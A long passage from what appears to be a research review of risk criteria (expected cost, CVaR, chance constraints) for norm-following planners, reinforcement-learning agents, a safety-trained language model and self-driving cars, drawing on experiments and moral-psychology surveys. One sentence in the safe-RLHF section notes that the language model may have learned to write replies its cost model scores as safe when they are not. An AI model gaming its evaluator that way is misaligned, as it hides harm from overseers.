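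The risk of moving over is just as sensitive to what the example leaves out. Wongpiromsarn based the case on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road, but the example contains no oncoming traffic. If a head-on collision at a closing speed of 30 metres per second were scored in the same way, it would have a cost of 900, and a one-in-4,000 chance of it would make moving over as risky as keeping speed.

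Examples like these can show what a criterion implies for given numbers and expose a rule that gives absurd results, but they cannot establish how often the criteria would disagree in real traffic or which would lead to fewer serious violations.

It is also unclear how well the planners would scale to larger problems. The running time of Kasenberg and Scheutz's method grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms the robot has 16 ways to keep or suspend them at each step, and with 20 it would have more than a million. Kolker and colleagues' insulin problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and they recommend their planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented their planner.

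Kasenberg and Scheutz also assume that the robot knows the probability of every result of every action, which they acknowledge is rarely true in practice. A robot without that knowledge has to learn from experience, which may include very few severe violations.

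## Training experiments on average and tail violations

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, and training shifts its policy towards whatever earned more reward. Each attempt is an episode, and the total reward from an episode is its return. Researchers can train otherwise identical agents under different criteria and then count the violations each one commits.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, made the most direct comparison for norms. Their agents play Craftax, a survival game in which a character gathers resources, makes better tools and tries to stay alive in randomly generated levels. They added three norms that an agent could gain by breaking:

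- **No Killing** forbids killing harmless creatures such as cows. They are easy food, but the agent can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability** allows 8 units of wood per episode and counts every further unit as a violation.
- **Proportional Force** forbids killing a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

### Four ways to train compliance

The simplest method subtracts 10 points for each violation, and some versions also end the episode after the first or fourth violation. Another method multiplies the penalty by a fixed weight, which Singh and colleagues varied from 0.1 to 10.

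A third method sets a budget for the average number of violations per episode. Training subtracts λ points for each violation and adjusts λ after every update:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average violations − budget))

Here η controls the size of the adjustment. The penalty grows while the agent is over budget and shrinks while it is under. This Lagrangian method is a standard way to impose an expected-cost constraint during training.

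The fourth method applies the budget to each episode separately. It counts an episode's return in full if the episode stays within budget and gives it almost no weight otherwise. It also applies a small penalty for each violation.

### Averaging first or scoring each episode

Let G be the pair of an episode's return and its number of violations, and let u be a utility function that turns this pair into one score. A designer can average G over episodes and then apply u, which gives u(E[G]), or apply u to each episode and then average the scores, which gives E[u(G)]. The two are equal if u is a weighted sum.

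It does make a difference if u contains a budget. Suppose the budget is one violation, the charge is 1 point per violation, and two agents have a return of 34 in every episode. The first commits one violation in each episode. The second commits none in nine episodes and ten in the tenth. Both average one violation, so the utility of their average results is 34 − 1 = 33. Scored episode by episode, the first agent still gets 33, but the second gets 34 nine times and −10 once, an average of 29.6. The first calculation lets the nine clean episodes offset the bad one.

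Singh and colleagues smooth the jump at the budget so that the agent can learn from it. As in planning for CVaR, the agent also keeps running totals, here of reward and violations.

### Results at similar returns

Singh and colleagues trained 183 agents, using three random seeds for each setting. They tested each setting on about 2,400 episodes, switching off the penalties and counting every violation.

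In the experiment, all four methods achieved roughly the same trade-off between average return and average violations. These averages depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so ten kills in one episode count the same as one kill in each of ten episodes. A suitable fixed weight can already achieve the best combinations of the two averages, so a per-episode rule cannot improve on them.

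They differed in how the violations were spread across episodes. The table shows the No Killing results for three agents with similar returns.

| Training method | Average return | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1 in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average budget of 0.5 (Lagrangian) | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
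| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The gap between the first two agents is real but small. It comes from about nine extra episodes in a thousand, and its exact size is uncertain because each setting had only three training runs. The third agent's tail is much worse, but its return is also about a point higher, and in this game a higher return generally comes with more violations. Another weight gave a return of 32.9 and a worst-tenth average of 1.18, so a weight between the two might have removed much of the difference in tails.

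The per-episode agent's advantage does not seem to come from the extra information it has about its running totals. When Singh and colleagues gave the same information to an agent trained with a fixed weight, its results stayed close to those of ordinary fixed-weight agents.

The difference was larger on Sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had a worst-tenth average of 1.14 and committed more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes. The nearest Lagrangian agent had a worst-tenth average of 3.73 and committed more than one violation in 55 per cent. The per-episode agent's two figures are compatible only if its training runs differed widely, because any run with two or more violations in a tenth of its episodes has a worst-tenth average of at least 2. One seed did collapse in training. The penalty for a violation was also nearly as large as the reward for committing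 one, so the agents had little reason to use their violation budget, which makes Sustainability the weaker test.

Strict compliance lowered the return under every method. Unconstrained agents had a return of about 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95 per cent of episodes. Agents that almost never killed one had returns of about 31 to 32, a loss of roughly 16 per cent. Allowing one violation reduced the loss to 2.9 points under the per-episode rule and 2.7 under the Lagrangian constraint, so the per-episode rule's shorter tail caused no detectable further loss. Raising the per-episode budget from one violation to four did not increase the return, but the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes rose to 2.10.

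Proportional Force revealed little about the methods because even unconstrained agents hardly ever broke it. Singh and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate their utility from examples of past episodes. None of the examples for this norm had more than one violation, and the network gave a higher score to an episode with three violations than to one with a single violation. A designer who learns violation costs from records that contain no severe breaches could have the same problem.

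### What the game leaves open

The per-episode rule still maximises an average. In effect, it is an expected-cost criterion whose violation cost jumps when the agent exceeds its budget. The experiment is therefore evidence against weighting all violations equally, rather than against expected cost in general.

The experiment covers a single game in which all violations of a norm are equally severe, so it does not test how an agent should weigh a rare grave breach against a likely minor one. Singh and colleagues used CVaR to measure the agents but not to train them, and they suggest a CVaR-constrained agent as a further comparison.

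The episode is also an arbitrary unit, like the trip or the million miles in a regulator's limit. An agent with a budget of one violation per episode can kill a cow in every episode without exceeding it.

### Training on the worst episodes

A Lagrangian method can constrain CVaR instead of the average, so that λ responds to the cost of the worst share of episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that CVaR is never lower than the average, so each update raises λ by at least as much as it would with the average, or lowers it by no more. Worst-case soft actor-critic (2021), an early method of this kind, estimates the tail by assuming that violation costs follow a bell curve. In the experiments of *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), that assumption underestimated the risk.

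*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with an expected-cost constraint in a small maze. A short path to the goal costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. A long path always costs 4, and the budget is 5. With a 15 per cent chance of a guard, the short path has an expected cost of 4.7, so an agent with an expected-cost constraint may take it. The short path's CVaR at level 0.95 is 20, so an agent with a CVaR constraint should take the long path.

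The expected-cost agent took the short path in all ten training runs. Worst-case soft actor-critic found the long path in only six, and in only three when the chance of a guard was 10 per cent. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither path. The CVaR constraint permits the long path, so this is not the standstill that critics of strict priority predict. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent overestimating that path's cost and exploring too little to correct the error. Their own method, which encourages the agent to try actions whose value is uncertain, found the long path in all ten runs, and in eight when the chance of a guard was 10 per cent.

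They also trained agents on two simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 10. The CVaR agents in the table used worst-case soft actor-critic with a constraint on the worst quarter of episodes.

| Task | Constraint | Reward | Average cost | Average cost in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | Expected cost | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| Reaching a goal | CVaR | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
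| Pressing buttons | Expected cost | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| Pressing buttons | CVaR | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |

CVaR reduced the tail cost by about two-thirds, but it also reduced the reward by 9 per cent on the first task and 31 per cent on the second. However, the CVaR agents nearly met their constraint, while the expected-cost agents exceeded even their own average budget, so the differences in the table partly reflect how well each constraint was enforced.

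A third test shows that an agent can lower its tail cost without preparing much better for rare events. The agent had to keep a building comfortable, limit its demand on the power grid and store energy for occasional power cuts. With a CVaR constraint on the monthly total, the average cost fell from 773 to 623 and the average of the worst 5% fell from 861 to 700. The tail fell mainly because costs fell across the whole distribution. Temperature control during power cuts barely improved, and the penalty for drawing on the grid more than doubled.

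### Small regular costs and rare spikes

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) came closer to testing the choice between likely minor violations and rare severe ones. Its simulated robots received a small penalty for each movement and an occasional larger one when their sensor readings passed a limit. Across 175 training runs with seven methods, 18 of the final policies, about one in ten, met the penalty budget on average but exceeded it in the tail, so checking only the average would have approved them.

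The amount of return lost by reducing tail cost varied widely between tasks. On one navigation task, a method that trains on the highest-cost episodes reduced the tail cost from 2.01 per step under a standard Lagrangian method to 0.05, with nearly the same return (17.1 against 18.8). For a hopping robot, it reduced the tail cost from 0.099 to 0.009, but the return fell from 3,498 to 607.

These figures are rough, because the tail cost is the highest cost in 20 test episodes. Average costs also fell about as sharply as tail costs, so the robots may just have become more cautious overall. Hou and colleagues' own method constrains the average cost and penalizes actions for which several cost predictors give different estimates. It had slightly lower tail costs than the CVaR method on two of the three navigation tasks, though results varied considerably between runs.

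### When the tail cannot be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard expected-cost methods on three navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the agents also exceeded the budget on average. The one agent that met it averaged 19 overall but 139 in its worst tenth of episodes, and it hardly performed the task.

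Stronger constraints did not make the agents safe. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, including two that penalised CVaR directly, in 38 training runs. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth average stayed above about 130. One possible reason is that an agent that stops inside a hazard zone incurs a cost at every remaining step.

In one run on a version of the task with two hazards, 94 per cent of episodes stayed within the cost budget of 25, so the agent would satisfy a chance constraint that allows a 10 per cent chance of exceeding it. The agent would fail a CVaR constraint with the same budget, because the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 116.

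Results were much better for simulated walking and running robots that had to obey a speed limit. An agent that combined a CVaR penalty with optimistic exploration met the tail limit in every run on three of four tasks. But when Tetteh and Fleming replaced CVaR with the average, the agent still met the limit in every run on both tasks they checked. Ordinary Lagrangian agents could also meet the limit when trained with an average budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though this was tested with only one seed.

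Using CVaR was not enough either. Worst-case soft actor-critic missed the limit on one robot, with a worst-tenth average of 180. It met the limit on another, but its return was −683, compared with 2,656 for the optimistic method.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Agents could do this on the speed-limit tasks but not on the navigation tasks. The two groups of tasks differ in many other ways, so Tetteh and Fleming don't claim to have shown the cause. McCarthy and colleagues did bring the tail close to the budget on modified versions of two of the navigation tasks, but they used shorter episodes, trained for five times as many steps, and defined the tail as the worst quarter or half rather than the worst tenth. Some of Tetteh and Fleming's agents may therefore have failed because of limited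 training or a stricter test, rather than because no agent could perform the task safely.

### A language model trained on tail costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, made a similar comparison with a small language model. A second model, trained on human judgements of harmfulness, gave each reply a violation score. Standard training limited the average score. The alternative compared the whole distribution of scores with the original model's and could give extra weight to the worst replies.

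With CVaR weights, 97 per cent of replies were safe, compared with 93 per cent under the average constraint. The most harmful replies had lower costs than the standard version's, but the average cost was higher, having fallen from the original model's level by only about 92 per cent as much. The CVaR version's replies also received lower scores from the model used to measure helpfulness.

The safety figures come from the same cost model that guided the training, so the language model may have learned to write replies that the cost model scores as safe even when they are not. On harmful prompts from a separate benchmark, a different AI judge rated the CVaR version's reply better in 29 per cent of comparisons, the standard version's better in 25 per cent, and the rest as ties. That difference is too small to show that the improvement carries over to new prompts.

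### Learning under a chance constraint

A chance constraint gives a learning agent little information, because the agent finds out only at the end of an episode whether a violation occurred. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) tried to train robots on a chance constraint directly, but learning tended to stall. They instead used an expected-cost constraint that implies the chance constraint. If the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.05, then by Boole's inequality the chance of any unsafe step in an episode is at most 5 per cent. As with equal shares of a risk budget, this constraint is much stricter than the designer intended if unsafe steps tend to occur together.

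Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to squat without dropping below a set height. Their method violated the limit less often than two standard expected-cost methods, and it performed better than one and about as well as the other. A fixed penalty of the right size worked equally well, but the right size depended heavily on the task. All of these methods constrained or penalised average costs, so the test is more informative about how to enforce such a constraint than about which criterion to use.

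*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) compares a chance constraint with an expected-cost substitute more directly. The agent controls a battery in a simulated power grid, and the chance that the total overload exceeds 0.3 must be at most 15 per cent. Keeping the average overload at or below 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 guarantees this, because a more than 15 per cent chance of an overload above 0.3 would be enough to push the average over 0.045. But the substitute also excludes policies that often cause overloads just below 0.3, which the chance constraint allows.

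In this example, the extra strictness reduced the return by less than 0.2 per cent. The learners differed more in how much data they needed. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the chance-constrained learner found the best policy in all 60 trials. Even with 10,000 samples, the expected-cost learner could not confirm that any policy was safe.

### The data needed for caution

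CVaR needs extra data partly because of how agents are trained. Common methods run a batch of episodes, keep only the worst share and discard the rest. At level 0.95, that leaves 50 episodes from a batch of 1,000. *Return Capping* (2025) notes that the discarded episodes include the most successful ones, so the agent cannot learn from its best performances. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls this problem "blindness to success". The problem may help explain why some cautious agents never learn to do the task.

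Better algorithms can reuse the discarded episodes, but they still need some of the extra data. For nested CVaR, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed. When the tail share is small, this bound roughly doubles each time the share is halved.

Chance constraints need more data when the best policy is close to the limit. Lu and Yi prove that the number of samples needed to confirm that a policy is safe grows with the inverse square of its safety margin, the gap between its risk and the limit. Under a 15 per cent limit, confirming a policy with a 14 per cent risk takes about 25 times as many samples as confirming one with a 10 per cent risk. If their learner cannot confirm any policy, it reports "unresolved" instead of choosing one. A grid operator can then keep the existing controller,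 but an agent already at work needs a fallback policy, which Lu and Yi's guarantee does not cover.

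## How people judge small risks, and how machines in use handle them

A designer who must set violation costs and choose a risk criterion may reasonably ask which risks other people would accept. Psychologists and philosophers have studied this with hypothetical emergencies, varying how likely a harm is and how many people it would affect. The criteria often imply different choices in these cases, so people's answers show which criterion best matches their judgments.

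### A small chance of killing many

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, asked 616 people online about Bob, who can fire a rocket at a stray missile heading for a house. The rocket will save everyone in the house, but its explosion may kill people in a field beneath it. Each participant judged one version. In the versions below, the house held five people and the expected number of deaths in the field was always one.

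| Risk to people in the field | Expected deaths | CVaR, level 0.95 | Worst case | Participants who would fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of killing 100 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 92% |
| 10% chance of killing 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 81% |
| 20% chance of killing 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 91% |
| 50% chance of killing 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Certain to kill 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 86% |

If all deaths count equally, holding fire scores 5 under every criterion. An agent that used CVaR at level 0.95 or the worst case would therefore refuse to fire in the first two rows. The participants were about as willing to fire there as in the other rows. With roughly 40 people per row, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Results were similar when the trade was less favourable. To save five people, 78 per cent would accept a 1 per cent chance of killing 400, and 64 per cent would kill four for certain.

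These answers look consistent with weighing expected cost, but not with counting every death equally. In a more abstract story, 110 people judged whether Harry should kill bystanders to save others from a terrorist attack. Only 27 per cent would have him kill 99 to save 100, compared with 48 per cent for killing one to save two and 80 per cent for killing one to save 100. An agent that minimised expected deaths would kill the bystanders in all three cases.

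Ryazanov and colleagues explain this by threshold deontology, the view that killing is wrong unless it does enough good. The threshold here is on the ratio of benefit to harm, not on probability. A person with threshold w acts if

expected lives saved / expected lives ended > w.

This is the same as minimising expected cost with each killing weighted w times as heavily as a death the agent fails to prevent. It is therefore close to the large finite weight that Huemer prefers to strict priority. On this reading, about half the participants had a w below 2 in the abstract story, and four-fifths had one below 100. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues point out in *Trolley Problems Reimagined* that the people Harry could save would also be victims of killing. The extra weight must therefore apply only to killings by the agent itself, as a violation cost does, not to all killings.

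People supported killing 100 to save 200 about as much as killing one to save two. If the badness of deaths levelled off as their number grew, as the badness of headaches does in one of Smith's proposals, 200 deaths would be barely worse than 100, and support should have been lower in the larger case.

### A sure harm to remove a remote danger

The choice at the parked lorry is between a likely minor violation and a remote severe one. Ryazanov and colleagues tested something closer to this choice in another experiment, with 603 people. Bob's rocket was certain to kill someone, but the missile might miss the house anyway. The researchers increased the number of people in the house as the missile's chance of hitting it fell, which kept the expected number saved the same.

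| Chance that the missile hits the house | Participants who would fire |
|---|---|
| 100% | 84% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 40% |

In one version, Bob could kill one person to remove a 1 per cent risk to 500. If he doesn't fire, the expected number of deaths is 5, the CVaR at level 0.95 is 100 and the worst case is 500. A more cautious criterion gives Bob more reason to fire, but the participants became less willing as the danger became less likely, even though it also became more severe. Ryazanov and colleagues estimate that people will accept a given harm for about half as much expected benefit if the benefit is certain.

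The decline could mean people partly ignore improbable disasters. An agent with a negligible-probability threshold between 1 and 10 per cent would fire in the first four rows and hold fire in the last. The averages show no such sudden drop, but averaging across people with different thresholds would hide it. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People generally prefer sure gains to uncertain ones, and they may also believe they have a strict duty not to kill but a looser duty to rescue, which leaves them free to favour rescues that are sure to work.

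Because the sure harm in this experiment is a killing, the experiment is a poor guide to how readily people would cross a solid line to avoid a remote risk. But the killing was equally certain in every row, so reluctance to kill cannot by itself explain why support fell by more than half.

### How high the risk ends up

Most experiments start with people who are in no danger unless someone acts. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, varied the risk bystanders already faced. In their scenario, Harry can save two people who will otherwise die, but his plan adds 25 percentage points to the risk that four bystanders will die. Participants rated their confidence that he should go ahead on a scale from −5 to 5.

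| Risk to the four bystanders | Average confidence | Worst case without the plan | Worst case with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 25% | 1.55 | 2 | 4 |
| From 25% to 50% | 1.19 | 6 | 4 |
| From 50% to 75% | 0.89 | 6 | 4 |
| From 75% to 100% | −0.55 | 6 | 4 |

The plan always adds one expected death and prevents two, so an agent that minimises expected deaths carries it out every time. An agent that minimises the worst case refuses only in the first row, where people were most willing to carry out the plan. CVaR at level 0.95 averages over the worst 5% of outcomes. It gives the same scores as the worst case here because every nonzero risk to the bystanders is greater than 5%.

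People therefore departed from expected cost in the opposite direction from the cautious criteria. They were most reluctant to remove someone's last chance of survival. In a direct comparison that Nelkin and colleagues describe, participants had no significant preference between raising the four bystanders' risk from 0 to 95 per cent and raising it from 95 to 100 per cent, although the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2, a nineteenfold difference.

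People also preferred to raise a risk of death from 5 to 50 per cent rather than from 50 to 95 per cent, so they were not avoiding only certain death. This resembles the limit on each potential victim's risk that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch propose, but people seem to give an individual's risk steadily more weight as it rises instead of setting one cut-off.

The same concern appeared when people compared two plans. One would kill one bystander for certain, and the other had a 25 per cent chance of killing four. Participants gave the plans nearly identical scores when rating them separately, but preferred the second when they had to choose, although its worst case and its CVaR at level 0.95 are both four times as high. They became indifferent when spreading the risk over more people increased the expected number of deaths, so they seem willing to accept somewhat more expected harm to avoid concentrating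 it on one person.

A designer who asks the public about one option at a time could miss this preference. Nelkin and colleagues do not think people's answers about single options conflict with their comparative answers, because a plan can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than another plan. An agent usually has several options, so the comparative answers are more relevant to it.

### Probability and severity on the road

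Driving involves much smaller risks, and a car has to divide them among road users even when nothing goes wrong. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, tested whether people want cars to minimise the probability of an accident or to consider its severity as well. Their three studies had 1,011 participants in the United States (Krügel, 2024, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*).

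Participants first considered a driverless trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person, and 92 per cent thought it should go towards the one. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting out of the way, the figure was 91 per cent. An agent that minimised the probability of an accident would have sent the trolley towards the five instead, since hitting them was now slightly less likely than hitting the one.

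Krügel and Uhl then raised the five people's chance of escape to 20, 50 and 80 per cent. Support for endangering the one person fell gradually, to 49 per cent in the last case. In that case both options have an expected cost of one death, because one option carries a 20 per cent chance of five deaths and the other carries one certain death.

The final study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car that had to put either five road workers or one worker at risk where the road narrowed. The single worker's risk was always 1 per cent, and the group's was 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 per cent. The answers were virtually the same as for the trolley, although the risks were far smaller. Comparing the last case of each study helps distinguish the criteria.

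| Criterion | Trolley: 20% chance of killing five, or one certain death | Car: 0.2% chance of hitting five, or 1% chance of hitting one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Tie | Tie |
| Worst case | Endanger the one | Endanger the one |
| CVaR, level 0.95 | Endanger the one | Tie |
| VaR, level 0.95 | Endanger the one | Tie |
| Threshold, ε = 0.005 | Tie | Endanger the five |
| Participants | Evenly split | Evenly split |

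Only expected cost predicts the even split in both cases. But individuals need not have been indifferent. Each participant judged one dilemma, so the split could also come from a mixture of people who always protect the larger group and people who respond mainly to probability. Expected cost also does not explain why support fell before the two options were equal, unless people differ in how much they weigh numbers or trust the stated chances.

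In a later study that Krügel describes, 1,807 people in Germany positioned a self-driving car between two other road users. Driving in the middle minimised the overall chance of a collision, but on average people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, and moved it further as the difference in passengers grew. For example, suppose a small shift to the right lowers the chance of hitting a car with four passengers by 2 in a billion and raises the chance of hitting a car with one passenger by 3 in a billion. Collisions become more likely overall, but the expected number of those passengers in a collision falls by 5 in a billion.

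The direction of the shift fits both expected cost and CVaR, since CVaR is proportional to expected cost as long as the total chance of a collision is smaller than the tail's probability. It does not fit the worst case, because every position leaves some chance of hitting the fuller car, so a worst-case rule gives no reason to move.

People positioned the car much the same way when they imagined themselves inside it, accepting more risk to themselves to spare a larger number of others. A follow-up study found that they understood where their own risk was lowest. In an earlier study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, where someone was certain to die, people approved of cars that sacrificed their passengers but did not want to buy one. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), most participants programmed a car to save five pedestrians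 instead of its driver, but their choices depended partly on the perceived risk of injury.

These preferences seem to vary little between cultures. Krügel and Uhl (2025) surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries for *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*. In every country, the vast majority weighed probability against severity instead of just minimising the chance of an accident.

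### A preference for staying in lane

People judge a manoeuvre by more than the harm it may cause. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) described a car that finds a pedestrian in its path. It can brake in its lane, or swerve while braking and endanger a bystander on the pavement. According to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release on the research, the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20, 50 or 80 per cent, and the chance of hitting the bystander was either 50 per cent or unknown. The first experiment had 872 participants.

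When staying in the lane carried a 20 per cent risk of hitting the pedestrian and swerving carried a 50 per cent risk of hitting the bystander, nobody chose to swerve. When both risks were 50 per cent, people found staying more acceptable, although the expected harm was equal. When the bystander's risk was unknown, about 70 per cent preferred to stay. In Mobility Lab's summary of an experiment with the same set-up, 66 per cent wanted an automated car to swerve when the pedestrian was more likely to be hit, and 75 per cent wanted a human driver to do so.

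CVaR at level 0.95 and the worst case would both rate all these options equally, because each has more than a 5 per cent chance of hitting one person. People clearly responded to probability, but they also favoured staying in the lane.

A designer could represent that advantage as the violation cost of leaving the lane. If hitting a person has a cost of 1 and leaving the lane has a cost of s, then in the most dangerous case the expected cost is 0.8 for braking in lane and s + 0.5 for swerving, so the car stays in lane if s is more than 0.3. Someone who would stay in lane even in that case may think leaving it is more than 30% as bad as hitting a person, but that seems implausibly high for breaking a traffic rule. They may instead distrust the stated chances or think the car can control a straight stop better than a swerve.

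Meder and colleagues call braking in lane a reasonable default. It follows the normal rules of driving, and the car can do it without knowing how likely a swerve is to hit a bystander. However, if that chance is actually very low, the default will cause deaths that a swerve would have prevented.

In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car's action after learning the outcome. If the car had stayed in its lane, their views of what it should have done did not depend on whether it hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40 per cent thought swerving was right when there was no collision, but fewer than 20 per cent did when it hit someone. A manufacturer that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason, separate from reducing harm, to prefer braking in lane. None of the risk criteria accounts for this effect of the actual outcome, because all of them score an action by its possible outcomes.

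### What stated judgements leave open

None of these experiments tested the very small risks that cause most of the problems for strict priority. The lowest stated chance of harming anyone was 1 per cent in the rocket experiments and 0.2 per cent in the roadwork study. Both are higher than the probabilities at which expected cost and CVaR switch at the parked lorry (0.09 and 0.005 per cent), and far higher than the one in 100 million risk of death on the drive to the pharmacy. The slider study of lane position involved everyday driving risks but showed them as bars of different lengths, so it reveals little about how people would treat a particular number. Whether people have a threshold for negligible risks, and where it lies, remains largely untested.

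The wording of a story can affect people's judgments as much as the risks in it. When Ryazanov and colleagues asked about killing one person to save two, 48 per cent supported it in the abstract story about Harry and 80 per cent in the more detailed one about the missile. This 32-point difference is twice the change they found in the main rocket experiment when the expected number of lives saved per life lost rose from 1.25 to 5. A designer who estimated the weight w separately from each story would get very different values.

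Participants may also not believe the stated probabilities. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* reports seven studies in which 968 people, though told explicitly what would happen, substituted their own estimates, and these influenced their moral judgements. This weakens some of the evidence that people give killing extra weight. Someone who refuses to kill 99 people to save 100 may just think that the plan has a 2 per cent chance of failing. At that risk, it would save 98 people on average, fewer than it kills. Doubt explains less when the choice is whether to kill one to save two, because a person who minimised expected deaths would refuse only if they thought the plan was more likely to fail than to work.

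Even a perfect measurement of public opinion would not show which criterion is right. Ryazanov and colleagues treat moral judgements as evidence to weigh against the plausibility of general principles, and say that a majority's approval does not make an action permissible. Krügel reviews further objections from philosophers, including that people may answer by gut feeling, that their preferences may be racist, and that most have little experience of automated cars. A survey also records what people choose without testing their reasons.

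Krügel still argues for consulting the public, because road users bear the risks and engineers who can calculate a risk have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable. That is a good reason to give people a say in how cars distribute risk, but a weaker reason to copy their average answer, especially where that answer depends on how the question is worded or who gets the blame.

### How engineers propose to weigh road risks

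Much of the engineering research that Krügel reviews makes avoiding collisions the car's highest priority and defines risk as the probability of a collision. This is a form of strict priority with a yes-or-no violation score, so a collision counts the same however many people are hit. A car that followed this rule literally would choose a 0.9 per cent chance of hitting five people over a 1 per cent chance of hitting one. Most participants rejected this kind of choice when the probabilities were close.

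Patents by Google and Waymo, its successor in driverless cars, describe something closer to expected cost. The car calculates the risk of each possible manoeuvre, including the risk to other road users, and picks the one with the highest expected utility, the standard economic measure that weights the value of each outcome by its probability. One version could give pedestrians extra consideration. Another patent describes a car that moves away from a lorry to protect itself, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other side. The same patent describes leaving more room for vulnerable road users such as cyclists.

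These patents show that engineers at one of the main developers considered weighing severity as well as probability, but they don't show which method the company's cars use. The choice of weights also determines who bears the risk. In the patent's lorry example, the small car's occupants would face more danger so that the self-driving car's passengers could face less.

Road planners make a similar trade when they replace junctions with roundabouts under Vision Zero, a policy that aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries in traffic. Krügel notes that roundabouts have more accidents overall but fewer serious ones, because vehicles move more slowly. A planner who only wanted to minimise the number of collisions would keep the junction. Expected cost favours the roundabout if serious injuries are weighted heavily enough, and CVaR may favour it too, because it reduces the number of serious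 accidents.

### Cars that stop, and cars that carry on

In early 2023, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of an important junction in San Francisco and caused a traffic jam in the morning rush hour. Krügel mentions the incident without giving a cause. A car can stop for at least three different reasons, so the incident may not be an example of the standstill that critics of strict priority predict.

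A stopped car may be giving a remote risk so much weight that stopping scores better than every way of moving. In that case, lowering the weight or ignoring the risk would get it moving again. It may instead have two equally important requirements, such as avoiding people on either side, and keep switching plans as its estimates shift. A tie-breaking rule or a penalty for changing plans would then help, but a negligible-risk threshold would not if both dangers were substantial. Or a sensor or program may have failed, in which case changing the risk criterion would probably do nothing. An observer could tell these explanations apart from the car's record of the options it considered and their scores, but not just from seeing that it had stopped.

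Another Waymo car did almost the opposite, driving on the wrong side of the road for nearly half a minute to pass people on unicycles and scooters. This resembles crossing the line at the parked lorry, but the violation lasted much longer and could have endangered oncoming traffic. A score that records only whether a car broke the rule would ignore how long the violation lasted.

A normally cautious manoeuvre, such as pulling over, can be dangerous. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. It then pulled over, dragging her several metres, and Cruise lost its licence. If a car's model leaves out the possibility that someone is trapped underneath, pulling over will count as safe under expected cost, CVaR and the worst case alike. Krügel says that the technology in automated vehicles is often not designed to detect accidents reliably, and no risk criterion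 can make up for that.

Article 31 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, sets out how human drivers must behave after a collision. According to Krügel, an amendment proposed in 2020 would exempt automated vehicles from this article and many other rules for drivers.

The public seems to care about these duties even when fulfilling them does not change the harm. Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe asked 1,138 people in the United States to choose between two courses of action for an automated vehicle, each with a risk of a fatal accident. In some versions, the vehicle would stop, call the police and record the accident after one kind of collision but not after the other. This difference substantially changed which course people preferred, although it did not affect the victims' chances of survival. Participants therefore gave weight to the norm itself, which a planner that counted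 only expected deaths would leave out. Most participants also believed that automated vehicles could already behave appropriately after a collision.

To follow such a rule, a car must decide how sure it needs to be that it has hit someone. If it stops whenever a collision is conceivable, it will stop at every bump, but if it waits for certainty, it may drive away from an injured person. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs 1 and leaving an injured person costs 1,000. A car that minimises expected cost should stop whenever the chance that it has hit someone is above 0.1 per cent. On a motorway, where an unnecessary stop might cost 50, it should stop only above 5 per cent.
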